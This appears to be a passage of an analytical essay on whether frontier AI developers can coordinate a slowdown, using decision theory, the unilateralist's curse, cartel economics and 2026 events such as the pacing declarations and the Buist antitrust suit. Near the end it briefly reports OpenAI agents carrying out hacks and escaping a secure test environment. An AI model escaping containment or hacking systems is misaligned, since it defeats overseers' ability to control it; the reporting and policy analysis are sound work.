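If new evidence convinced all four that the danger was 17 percent, the less worried developer would hold back, but the tolerant one and the one keen to win would still proceed. A pledge to share profits, like the windfall clause Bova and colleagues propose, could stop the developer keen to win by lowering its *W*. Legal liability for the harm might stop the tolerant one by raising its *L*.

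The rule assumes that a developer can avoid the disaster by holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a developer cannot do this in a race to build human-level AI, because a disaster would harm the winner and the loser alike. If a rival will take the step anyway, the developer faces the same loss whatever it does. Its choice then depends only on the prize, so it races however large the loss *L* is.

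This argument works only if the developer's own step adds no danger, for instance because both systems share the same hidden flaw. Suppose instead that the rival's system has a 10 percent chance of causing disaster and the developer's own system has an independent 10 percent chance. Pressing on raises the total risk from 10 to 19 percent, which adds 0.09*L* to the developer's expected loss, and gives the developer an 81 percent chance of enjoying *W*. If *W* is 1, pressing on is worthwhile only if *L* is below 9, which is also the condition when there is no rival.

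### The least cautious developer

When several developers can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious of them determines whether it happens. Suppose they all agree on the size of the danger, but the maximum risk each will accept is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 percent. The average maximum is 10 percent regardless of the number of developers, but the highest in the group averages 13 percent with two developers, 17 percent with five and 18 percent with ten. Adding developers therefore lowers the effective safety standard, even if the newcomers are as cautious on average as everyone else.

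Most of this decline comes from the first few developers, because the tenth is unlikely to be more reckless than all the other nine. A newcomer with a cut-off outside the usual range, such as 40 percent, would lower the standard far more than several typical newcomers. The standard can also fall without a newcomer, when a reckless developer that was behind becomes capable of taking the step.

A government can raise its developers' cut-offs by treating second place as intolerable. Rendall and colleagues expect that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. In September 2026, Bessent said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios. Taken literally, his statement makes *W* enormous. If *W* were nine times *L*, the cut-off would be 90 percent, and even an official who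 fully accepted the researchers' warnings would proceed.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers with the same goals and the same cut-off for acceptable risk can still act recklessly, because they can misjudge the risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several parties who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a step that affects the rest, and each decides using its own estimate of whether the step would do good. Some estimates are too high and some too low, so a harmful step goes ahead if the most optimistic party wrongly thinks it would do good.

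If each of *n* developers independently has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step safe, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 10 percent, that chance is 65 percent for ten developers. As the group grows, the average of their estimates of the step's safety becomes more accurate, but the most optimistic estimate moves further from the truth.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the curse with the rabbits of Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and they became the country's most reviled pest.

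The unilateralist's curse can also work against restraint that needs every developer's consent, because a single developer can block a worthwhile pause if it wrongly thinks the pause is unnecessary.

The formula assumes independent mistakes, but AI developers read much of the same research and learn of the same incidents. Suppose each developer still has a 10 percent chance of error, but they all share one judgment half the time and judge independently otherwise. The table shows the chance that at least one takes the harmful step.

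| Developers | Always independent | Common judgment half the time | Always a common judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |

Correlated errors in judging risk weaken the effect of having more developers, and perfectly correlated errors remove it. But when the shared judgment is wrong, all the developers make the same mistake and none of them is left to object.

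Experts' opinions seem to cluster. In a 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 43 percent of AI experts agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but safety researchers rejected this much more strongly than academics and engineers did. Two developers who hire from different communities may therefore be less likely to make the same mistakes than two who hire from the same one.

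### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose that a party in this position should make itself less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest several ways to do so, which can be compared using their model. Suppose five developers each estimate a step's value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The table shows how often the step goes ahead when its true value is −1 and when it is +1.

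| How the developers decide | Harmful step goes ahead | Beneficial step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| One developer decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All pool their evidence and use the average | 1% | 99% |

Pooling evidence works best here, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that parties may not know who else is involved, that sharing information can itself be dangerous, and that people often disagree even after hearing the same facts. Competing AI developers also have commercial reasons to keep their evidence private.

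Developers can adopt the higher bar of 1.13 without communicating. A developer's decision matters only if all the others have decided against the step, and in that case its estimate is probably too optimistic. It should therefore discount that estimate, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth. Each developer should discount more when there are more developers. In the model, the best bar is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four.

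*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* builds on this reasoning to argue that the curse is not inevitable. In one of its examples, 15 parties each have a 75 percent chance of judging a step correctly. If they all follow their own judgment, a harmful step goes ahead 99 percent of the time. If they all allow for one another's reasoning, each acts on a favorable judgment only about 15 percent of the time, and the harmful step goes ahead 43 percent of the time. A majority vote would cut this to 2 percent. The parties in this example don't care who takes the step, but an AI developer gains from taking it itself, so it has less reason to doubt its own optimism.

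Parties who cannot correct their beliefs can still agree to follow a common decision. Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing laws, holding a majority vote, or acting only if a majority would probably have voted in favor. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

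National laws solve the problem only within a country, because the government that judges a step most favorably is the most likely to allow it. A vote can also fail because a party takes part while intending to press ahead whatever the result. And a vote among those able to take the step leaves out anyone who thought the ability too dangerous to acquire. This bias could be large in AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who thought Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives", left Anthropic in September 2026, so a vote among the staff of frontier developers would no longer include him.

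A broader objection is that people who acted alone have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* mentions Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissent already discourage too many people like them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have partly offset excessive deference to authority. When money and rivalry push frontier AI developers forward, they have no excessive deference for the curse to offset.

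In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) objects that societies already catch many errors of this kind. For example, a chemist can safely send a doubtful drug candidate on to trials, because the trials will look for side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such checks exist, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and considers future AI an example of all three.

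### When caution leads a developer to defect

A developer that dislikes risk may be less willing to restrain itself if it most fears being the only one to do so. For example, a developer in a stag hunt might get 4 if it and its rival both restrain themselves, 0 if it alone does, and 2 if it defects, whatever the rival does. A developer that cares only about its average payoff restrains itself if it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival will do the same.

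Economists often represent dislike of risk by assuming that satisfaction grows more slowly than the payoff, for example as its square root. Defecting then gives a satisfaction of 1.41, while restraining gives 2 if the rival also restrains and 0 otherwise. The developer now needs to be 71 percent confident that its rival will restrain. In a group of five where everyone must restrain, it would need to be 92 percent confident in each of its four rivals, compared with 84 percent if it didn't dislike risk.

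Two theoretical papers generalize this result. *Playing it Safe* (2023) shows that greater dislike of risk can change which choice is best against a rival who is equally likely to make either choice. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that large populations whose members keep adjusting their choices settle in the long run on the choice with the better worst outcome if they dislike risk enough. If they like risk enough, they settle on the choice with the higher payoff when everyone makes it.

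This reasoning assumes that defection is the safe choice, but it isn't if racing may end in disaster. Suppose defecting yields 4 half of the time and 0 otherwise, instead of a certain 2. The average is unchanged, but the developer's expected satisfaction falls from 1.41 to 1, and it again needs only 50 percent confidence. If a disaster were worse than restraining alone, and restraint made it less likely, dislike of risk would favor restraint. Equally cautious developers may therefore act differently, with one racing because it mainly fears losing to China and another holding back because it mainly fears its own AI.

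Experimenters use the same method to remove the effect of risk attitudes. They pay participants in chances of winning a fixed prize, so in theory everyone should maximize that chance. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined eight earlier stag-hunt experiments (970 participants) and ran a new one. Paying people this way did not significantly change how often they chose the cooperative action in either the earlier experiments or the new one.

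The amount of doubt about the other player that cooperation could withstand had a much clearer effect. In two of the 18 versions of the game, cooperating was the better choice even if the other player had up to a two-thirds chance of defecting, and most participants in those versions were cooperating by the eighth round. In versions where cooperation could withstand less doubt, the cooperation rate ranged from 0 to 90 percent.

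Some studies find that temperament affects how people play these games. In *Risk preferences, responsibility, and self-monitoring in a Stag Hunt*, people who disliked risk chose the risky action less often. Being responsible for another player, as executives and officials are responsible for others, seemed to strengthen this tendency. *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016) identified a group of "pessimists" who chose the action with the best worst-case payoff. They scored 0.73 on an indirect measure of risk aversion, compared with 0.32 for "optimists", who aimed for the highest payoff.

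These studies compare people who may differ in more than their dislike of risk, so they are weaker evidence about its effect than experiments that change how people are paid. Appetite for risk did not predict unsafe play in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment either. A player's reputation for caution may matter more than the caution itself. *Risk attitudes and the stag-hunt game* (Buyukboyaci, 2014) found that telling players about their opponents' risk attitudes affected their willingness to cooperate, which is the risky choice in that game. A developer that trusts its rival's intentions might therefore still defect if it thinks the rival is too risk-averse to cooperate.

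### What developers say about the danger

Heads of AI companies disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates of 10 to 25 percent from Amodei and about 20 percent from Elon Musk of xAI. Altman gave no number but said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

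In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

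These numbers are hard to compare because some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate is 10 to 20 percent, called any such figure "a wild guess".

A high estimate of the danger also doesn't make a developer cautious. Amodei's estimate is above the researchers' median, yet Anthropic is one of the fastest developers. By the simple rule, a developer that puts the danger at 25 percent and still proceeds must value success at least a third as much as it fears disaster. But leaders such as Amodei seem more likely to proceed because they think others would build the technology anyway, or that their own participation makes it safer.

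Developers can disagree widely about the danger and still have reason to accept common limits. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a common rule on pace cuts the chance of catastrophe to 5.8 percent if racing at full speed would make it 75 percent, and to 3.8 percent if racing would make it 25 percent. The benefit of coordination is smaller when the danger is lower, at 21 percentage points instead of 69, but it is still large.

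### Whether incidents have brought views closer

An incident can make all developers more worried without bringing their estimates of the risk closer together. Suppose one developer puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent and another at 25 percent. They then see an incident that both consider twice as likely if AI is heading for disaster as if it is not. Their estimates rise to 9.5 and 40 percent, so the gap grows from 20 to about 30 points. If the first developer would stop only at 10 percent, it still continues. The gap would fall below 20 points only after six such incidents.

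The incidents of 2026 changed some developers' behavior. OpenAI, for example, paused part of its work after its agents carried out hacks. But Musk and Amodei gave their numerical estimates before Hinton gave his in August, so those estimates cannot show whether the incidents changed how large Musk or Amodei thinks the danger is.

Developers also draw different lessons from the same events. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the hacks "early warning shots" in October (The News International, *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, 2026). He said that current systems could not yet do major damage, but that worse incidents could come within a year or two if security did not catch up. Better security might be enough to prevent the hacks Hassabis describes, but not the alignment failures that worry Pachocki. In *P(doom)* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher agreed with all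 of Amodei's observations and most of his concerns, but strongly opposed the essay that called for pacing.

Even people who agree that the danger is grave can disagree about how much restraint it calls for. In November Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after a new frontier model's training ends before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

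## Would an agreement among AI firms to slow down hold together?

AI firms that agreed to slow down would resemble a cartel, a group of competitors that jointly restrict output or raise prices. Cartel members earn more if they all keep the agreement, but each can temporarily earn even more by secretly breaking it. Most countries ban cartels, so courts will not enforce their agreements. Some cartels still last for years because their members expect to lose more if the agreement ends than they could gain by cheating.

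### Detection and punishment

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that a cartel's main problem is catching members who secretly cut their prices. A firm often cannot see what its rivals charge, so it has to infer price cuts from lost customers, some of whom it would have lost by chance. Suppose a cheat wins an extra 4 percent of the market. A single rival would lose the whole 4 percent and probably notice, while eight equal rivals would each lose half a percent and may not suspect cheating. Stigler also observed that collusion works best against buyers who report the prices they are offered, such as governments that publish the bids for their contracts.

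Detection deters cheating only if a penalty follows. James Friedman showed in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) that the threat of returning to ordinary competition can be enough. Each firm keeps the agreement as long as all the others do, and competes forever after anyone breaks it. If the firms care enough about the future, the agreement holds without an outside authority to enforce it.

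How much they must care follows from three amounts. Let *A* be a firm's profit in each period under the agreement, *D* its profit in the one period when it cheats before the others respond, and *P* its profit in each period after that, when everyone competes. The discount factor, δ, is the weight the firm puts on profits one period later. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 100 in the next period is worth 90 now. Keeping the agreement forever is then worth *A*/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth *D* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

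δ ≥ (*D* − *A*)/(*D* − *P*).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the minimum weight that firms must put on future profits for keeping the agreement to be worth more than the one-time gain from breaking it.

Suppose five firms sell the same product and customers always buy from the cheapest. Together they can earn 100 per period, or 20 each. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all 100, but the price war that follows drives everyone's profit to 0. The critical discount factor is therefore (100 − 20)/(100 − 0), or 0.8. With *n* firms it is 1 − 1/*n*, which rises with *n* because each firm's share of the agreed profit shrinks while a cheat can still take all of it.

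A firm gains less by cheating if the firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price, because its extra output lowers the price and it cannot take over its rivals' sales. If each additional unit sold lowers the price by the same amount, and all firms have the same constant cost per unit, the critical discount factor is (*n* + 1)²/(*n*² + 6*n* + 1). In the table, the firms' joint profit under the agreement is again 100.

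| Firms | Quantity competition: profit under the agreement | Profit while cheating | Profit after the agreement ends | Critical discount factor, quantity competition | Critical discount factor, price competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 56.3 | 44.4 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 20 | 36.0 | 11.1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10 | 30.3 | 3.3 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

More firms make an agreement harder to keep in both cases, but the effect is much stronger under price competition. AI firms probably fall between the two. Customers can switch quickly to a better model, but a firm that pulls ahead needs enough chips to serve them all.

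A period here means the time before rivals respond to a breach, so slow detection also makes agreements harder to keep. Suppose each firm values next year's profits at 90 percent of this year's. Under price competition, two firms could keep an agreement if breaches went unpunished for up to 6.6 years. The limit falls to 2.1 years for five firms and one year for ten. Ordinary companies can usually discover a price cut within a year.

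### When the firms differ

An agreement lasts only if every member prefers to keep it, so it depends on the member with the most to gain from cheating or the least to fear from punishment. Under price competition, that is the firm with the smallest market share. A firm with share *s* needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s* to stay in the agreement. Five equal firms each need 0.8, but a firm with only 5 percent of the market needs 0.95. The others could give that firm a larger share to keep it in, but they would then have less reason to stay themselves.

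The largest firm can also be the hardest to keep in an agreement. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2002), in *Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, studied price competition among firms that can each serve only a limited number of customers. Suppose there are 100 customers, who will each pay up to 1 for a single unit, and five firms that can produce 120 units between them at no cost. The firms divide the market in proportion to their capacity. The table compares one of five equal firms with the largest firm in a group where one can produce 60 units and the other four 15 each.

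| Firm | Profit under the agreement | Profit while cheating | Profit after the agreement ends | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five equal firms | 20 | 24 | 4 | 0.20 |
| The largest of five unequal firms | 50 | 60 | 40 | 0.50 |

The large firm has more spare capacity to exploit a breach. It also has less to fear from a price war, because the other four can serve only 60 customers at full capacity. The remaining 40 have to buy from the large firm at whatever price it sets. When the smaller firms cannot supply the whole market, the critical discount factor equals the largest firm's share of total capacity.

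Two equal firms with the same total capacity would also need a discount factor of 0.5, so in this example five equal firms can keep the agreement more easily than two. Each of the five has little spare capacity to cheat with, and its rivals can take nearly all its customers in response. More firms therefore make collusion harder only if a cheat can expand quickly. For the same reason, the AI developer with the most computing power would be the hardest to discipline. A small developer with few customers would have the least reason to keep the agreement, unless it also had too few chips to benefit from breaking it.

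### Experiments and real cartels

The critical discount factor shows when firms could keep an agreement, but they may still fail to reach one. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) reviewed earlier experiments on quantity competition and ran new ones with two to five firms. Participants played the firms and could not talk to each other. Pairs sometimes colluded, and groups of three tended to produce about as much as theory predicts without collusion. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some competed so hard that they made little profit.

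In the formula for quantity competition, the critical discount factor rises only from 0.53 with two firms to 0.61 with four, which hardly explains such a sharp change. It seems more likely that silent participants could not tell what the others intended. A firm that cuts its output can hope that a single rival will understand why and do the same. Three rivals may respond differently from one another, and the firm cannot punish one without punishing them all.

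*Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) tested how much talking helps firms collude. Groups of two, four, six or eight firms competed on price, with or without the chance to exchange messages. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, and most in medium-sized groups. Pairs needed it less because they could often collude without it. Groups that had talked also continued to collude after the researchers stopped the messages. Agreements among AI firms might likewise outlast the meetings that produced them, at least while conditions stayed the same.

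Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed many studies of real cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). The average cartel lasted about five years, but many lasted more than ten and others broke up within a year. Cheating ended some of them, but new competitors were a greater problem, as was the need to revise the agreement when demand, costs or technology changed. Cartels that had set up an organization that could make such revisions did better.

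Levenstein and Suslow's later study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were less likely to collapse. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, for example, members that sold more than their quota had to buy from members that sold less. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. This suggests that agreements rarely recover once members start punishing each other, but it does not refute Friedman, because a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out.

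An agreement that lasted five years would more than cover the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work. But these averages come mostly from cartels that authorities discovered, and from industries such as chemicals, where products change slowly. AI firms would have to revise their agreement much more often, because a limit could become obsolete within months.

### How an AI slowdown differs from a cartel

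Rivals can hear about a firm's price cut from its customers, but a firm that trains a model faster than it promised doesn't have to tell anyone until it releases the model. Fudenberg and Koh's model of deployment lags shows that the firm may then keep its advantage even if the others respond at once. Embedded evaluators could make a breach visible earlier, much as published bids do in Stigler's example. Amodei wants them to monitor training as well as finished models, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

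Cartels also depend on the expectation of future business. If firms know which round will be the last, they have no reason to keep the agreement in that round. They then have nothing to lose by breaking it in the round before, and so on back to the start. An uncertain ending is less damaging, but it still shortens how long a breach can go unpunished before cheating becomes worthwhile. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance each year that the competition ends for everyone, regardless of who has kept the agreement. With the same 90 percent weight on next year's profits and price competition, the longest delay in punishment that the agreement can survive falls from 6.6 years to about 13 months for two firms. For five firms it falls to four months, and for ten firms to two. A six-month secret project could therefore break an agreement among five firms but not one between two.

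The problem is worse if a firm can end the competition by cheating. Suppose a firm that secretly races has a probability *q* of winning the whole market permanently before its rivals can respond, and that if it fails, a price war leaves it with nothing. Keeping the agreement gives each of *n* firms 1/*n* of the market's profits, so even an extremely patient firm will cheat if *q* is above 1/*n*. Two firms could keep their agreement as long as a cheat had less than a 50 percent chance of winning outright. The limit would be 20 percent among five firms and 10 percent among ten. Cartels rarely face this problem because a cement producer, for example, can't win its market permanently by cutting prices for three months.

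A breach might contribute to a disaster, which gives AI firms a reason to comply that ordinary cartels lack. How much this helps depends on what the firms think they would lose. If the five firms that compete on price and earn 20 each have a discount factor of only 0.75, keeping the agreement is worth 80 to a firm and breaking it is worth 100, so the firm cheats. Now suppose that cheating also adds a 5 percent risk of disaster. If the disaster would only destroy the firm's later profits, the risk changes nothing, because the price war would destroy them anyway. If the people in charge put their loss at 500, because they value their own lives and everyone else's, the risk reduces the value of cheating by 25, to 75, which is less than the 80 from keeping the agreement.

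The same danger makes Friedman's punishment more frightening but harder to carry out. If one firm breaks a slowdown, the others can punish it by racing too, but that would make all of them less safe, so a cheat may expect them to hesitate. A better penalty would hurt the cheat without speeding anyone up. Kapelko's proposed intermediary, for example, would exclude the cheat from shared computing power.

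Firms may also gain less from complying than members of a cartel, who earn more as soon as prices rise. According to Huamani and Chan, Altman expects safety measures such as monitoring to have significant costs, although he thinks pacing is worth them. If all the firms slowed down, they could save some of the enormous sums they spend on training new models. Larger savings would make the agreement easier to keep, but would also make it look more like a cartel.

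### The declarations of July and September 2026

AI companies began to discuss a joint slowdown openly in the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This is close to the first half of Friedman's strategy, in which a firm cooperates as long as everyone else does. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with dangerous technologies, had called for a six-month pause in training, but its appeal lacked any means of verification, and no lab paused.

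The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause.

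Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July statement, Axios reported. The company also endorsed the idea in its own name, writing that AI might one day speed up the development of new models so much that the world would have to pace it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In cartel terms, the statement was an attempt to solve the detection problem (how to tell whether members are cheating) before negotiating any limits.

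In a September 4 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the morning of September 12. Berkowitz recounts that Musk, who had not joined the July statement, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at midday that developers needed to pace the frontier. Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. A cartel theorist would have asked about those details first, because the companies had not yet settled what "slow" meant, and a firm cannot detect a breach of an undefined limit.

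David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposals would look like an election ploy or a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Sacks was right that each company could slow down on its own, and doing so would have been stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay. But a company that refuses to slow down alone may still sincerely want a joint slowdown. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does worse by cooperating alone.

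The companies took some steps without new legislation. Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on September 15 that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Private work of this kind is better evidence of a real agreement than four public endorsements, but it also created a legal risk.

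### Why US law stands in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se, because competitors would be promising to limit what they develop and sell.

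Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition leads to better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI firms, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

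The legal risk depends on how the companies design a pause. Under a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead discusses, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it, and the others would then pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. There would be little legal risk if each company decided for itself whether to pause, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. A binding contract among the companies would be the riskiest. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would fall in between. They would be easier to defend than a joint contract, although one company's failed test would still restrict its rivals' output.

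Commitments, inspections and penalties for defection make a slowdown more likely to last, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement exists. It is legally safest for each company to slow down independently and watch whether the others follow. In Huck and colleagues' experiments, coordination without communication sometimes worked between two firms but never among four or five. Fonseca and Normann found that groups of about that size gained the most from talking. The law therefore discourages the four companies that endorsed pacing in September from coordinating explicitly, which is probably the form of coordination they need most.

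### The lawsuit and the waiver

In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, filed on September 18 in federal court in northern California, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that a slowdown gives subscribers less for their money, and they seek triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement.

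The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", Stan reports. It contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and they trace the coordination back to the July statement. They argue that Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver proves he knew the conduct was coordination, and that the decision to proceed without one proves intent.

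The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving AI safety to private agreements among powerful companies is itself dangerous.

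Four executives agreed that AI should advance more slowly, but the public statements cited in the complaint do not specify how much any company should slow down or when. This lack of specific terms was the slowdown's main weakness, and it also seems to be the weakest point in the plaintiffs' case. The weeks of joint work that Lehane described could matter more, depending on whether the companies discussed safety methods or limits on development. A case like this can discourage cooperation long before a court decides it, because each new meeting might produce more evidence for the plaintiffs.

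Amodei had tried to avoid this problem by asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He thought the government could mediate these conversations or permit them. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said on September 14 that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The two positions are compatible if the early work consists of tests and evaluators that each company could adopt alone, but they conflict once the companies start to discuss a common limit on pace, because Amodei's lawyers would presumably want the waiver first.

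Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposed any waiver. He argued that a few powerful labs in one country would set both the standards and the speed limit for everyone else, and that commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology in private. Cohere competes with these labs, so Gomez has his own reasons to worry about rules they write. But competitors outside a cartel often benefit from its higher prices, and they would have little reason to complain about a slowdown that bound only the participating labs. His objection makes more sense if those labs' standards would eventually apply to Cohere too.

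US officials have been just as suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulation would protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

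The companies nevertheless approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, an article by the legal news service Law360. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away. The article describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay.

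Solutions less ambitious than an antitrust waiver might be enough for some kinds of cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust action could deter labs from testing models jointly, sharing information about dangers and pooling resources. An article in Lawfare suggested that the FTC and the Justice Department could issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

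The two agencies had opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors on February 23, months before the September declarations. In its response, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University, praised collaboration in AI but said the main question was whether it would harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Joint research on detecting deception in AI models would easily pass that test, but a limit on how quickly models improve might fail it unless the agencies counted a lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit to consumers.

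### After the declarations

Some development slowed in the weeks that followed, largely because of accidents at one company. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI had paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI stopped to repair its own security, not to honour an agreement with its rivals, so its pause does not show that Anthropic, Google or SpaceXAI would have stopped with it.

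By November the clearest progress was on inspection. Embedded evaluators were working at Anthropic, and Amodei noted that the White House had backed similar arrangements across the industry in an accord on superintelligence. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had warned in September that such audits would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until companies made their commitments definite and public. A company that can dismiss its inspectors could do so just before breaking the agreement, although the dismissal would warn the other companies.

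Anthropic set its limits on pace unilaterally, including its 14-day delay in using new models for research. A rival can match a limit like that without meeting with Anthropic, which reduces the legal risk. But 14 days is a small sacrifice, so rivals would learn little about whether Anthropic would keep a stricter limit while they were catching up.

Amodei also asked for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. It would also penalize violations whether or not other companies were willing to race.

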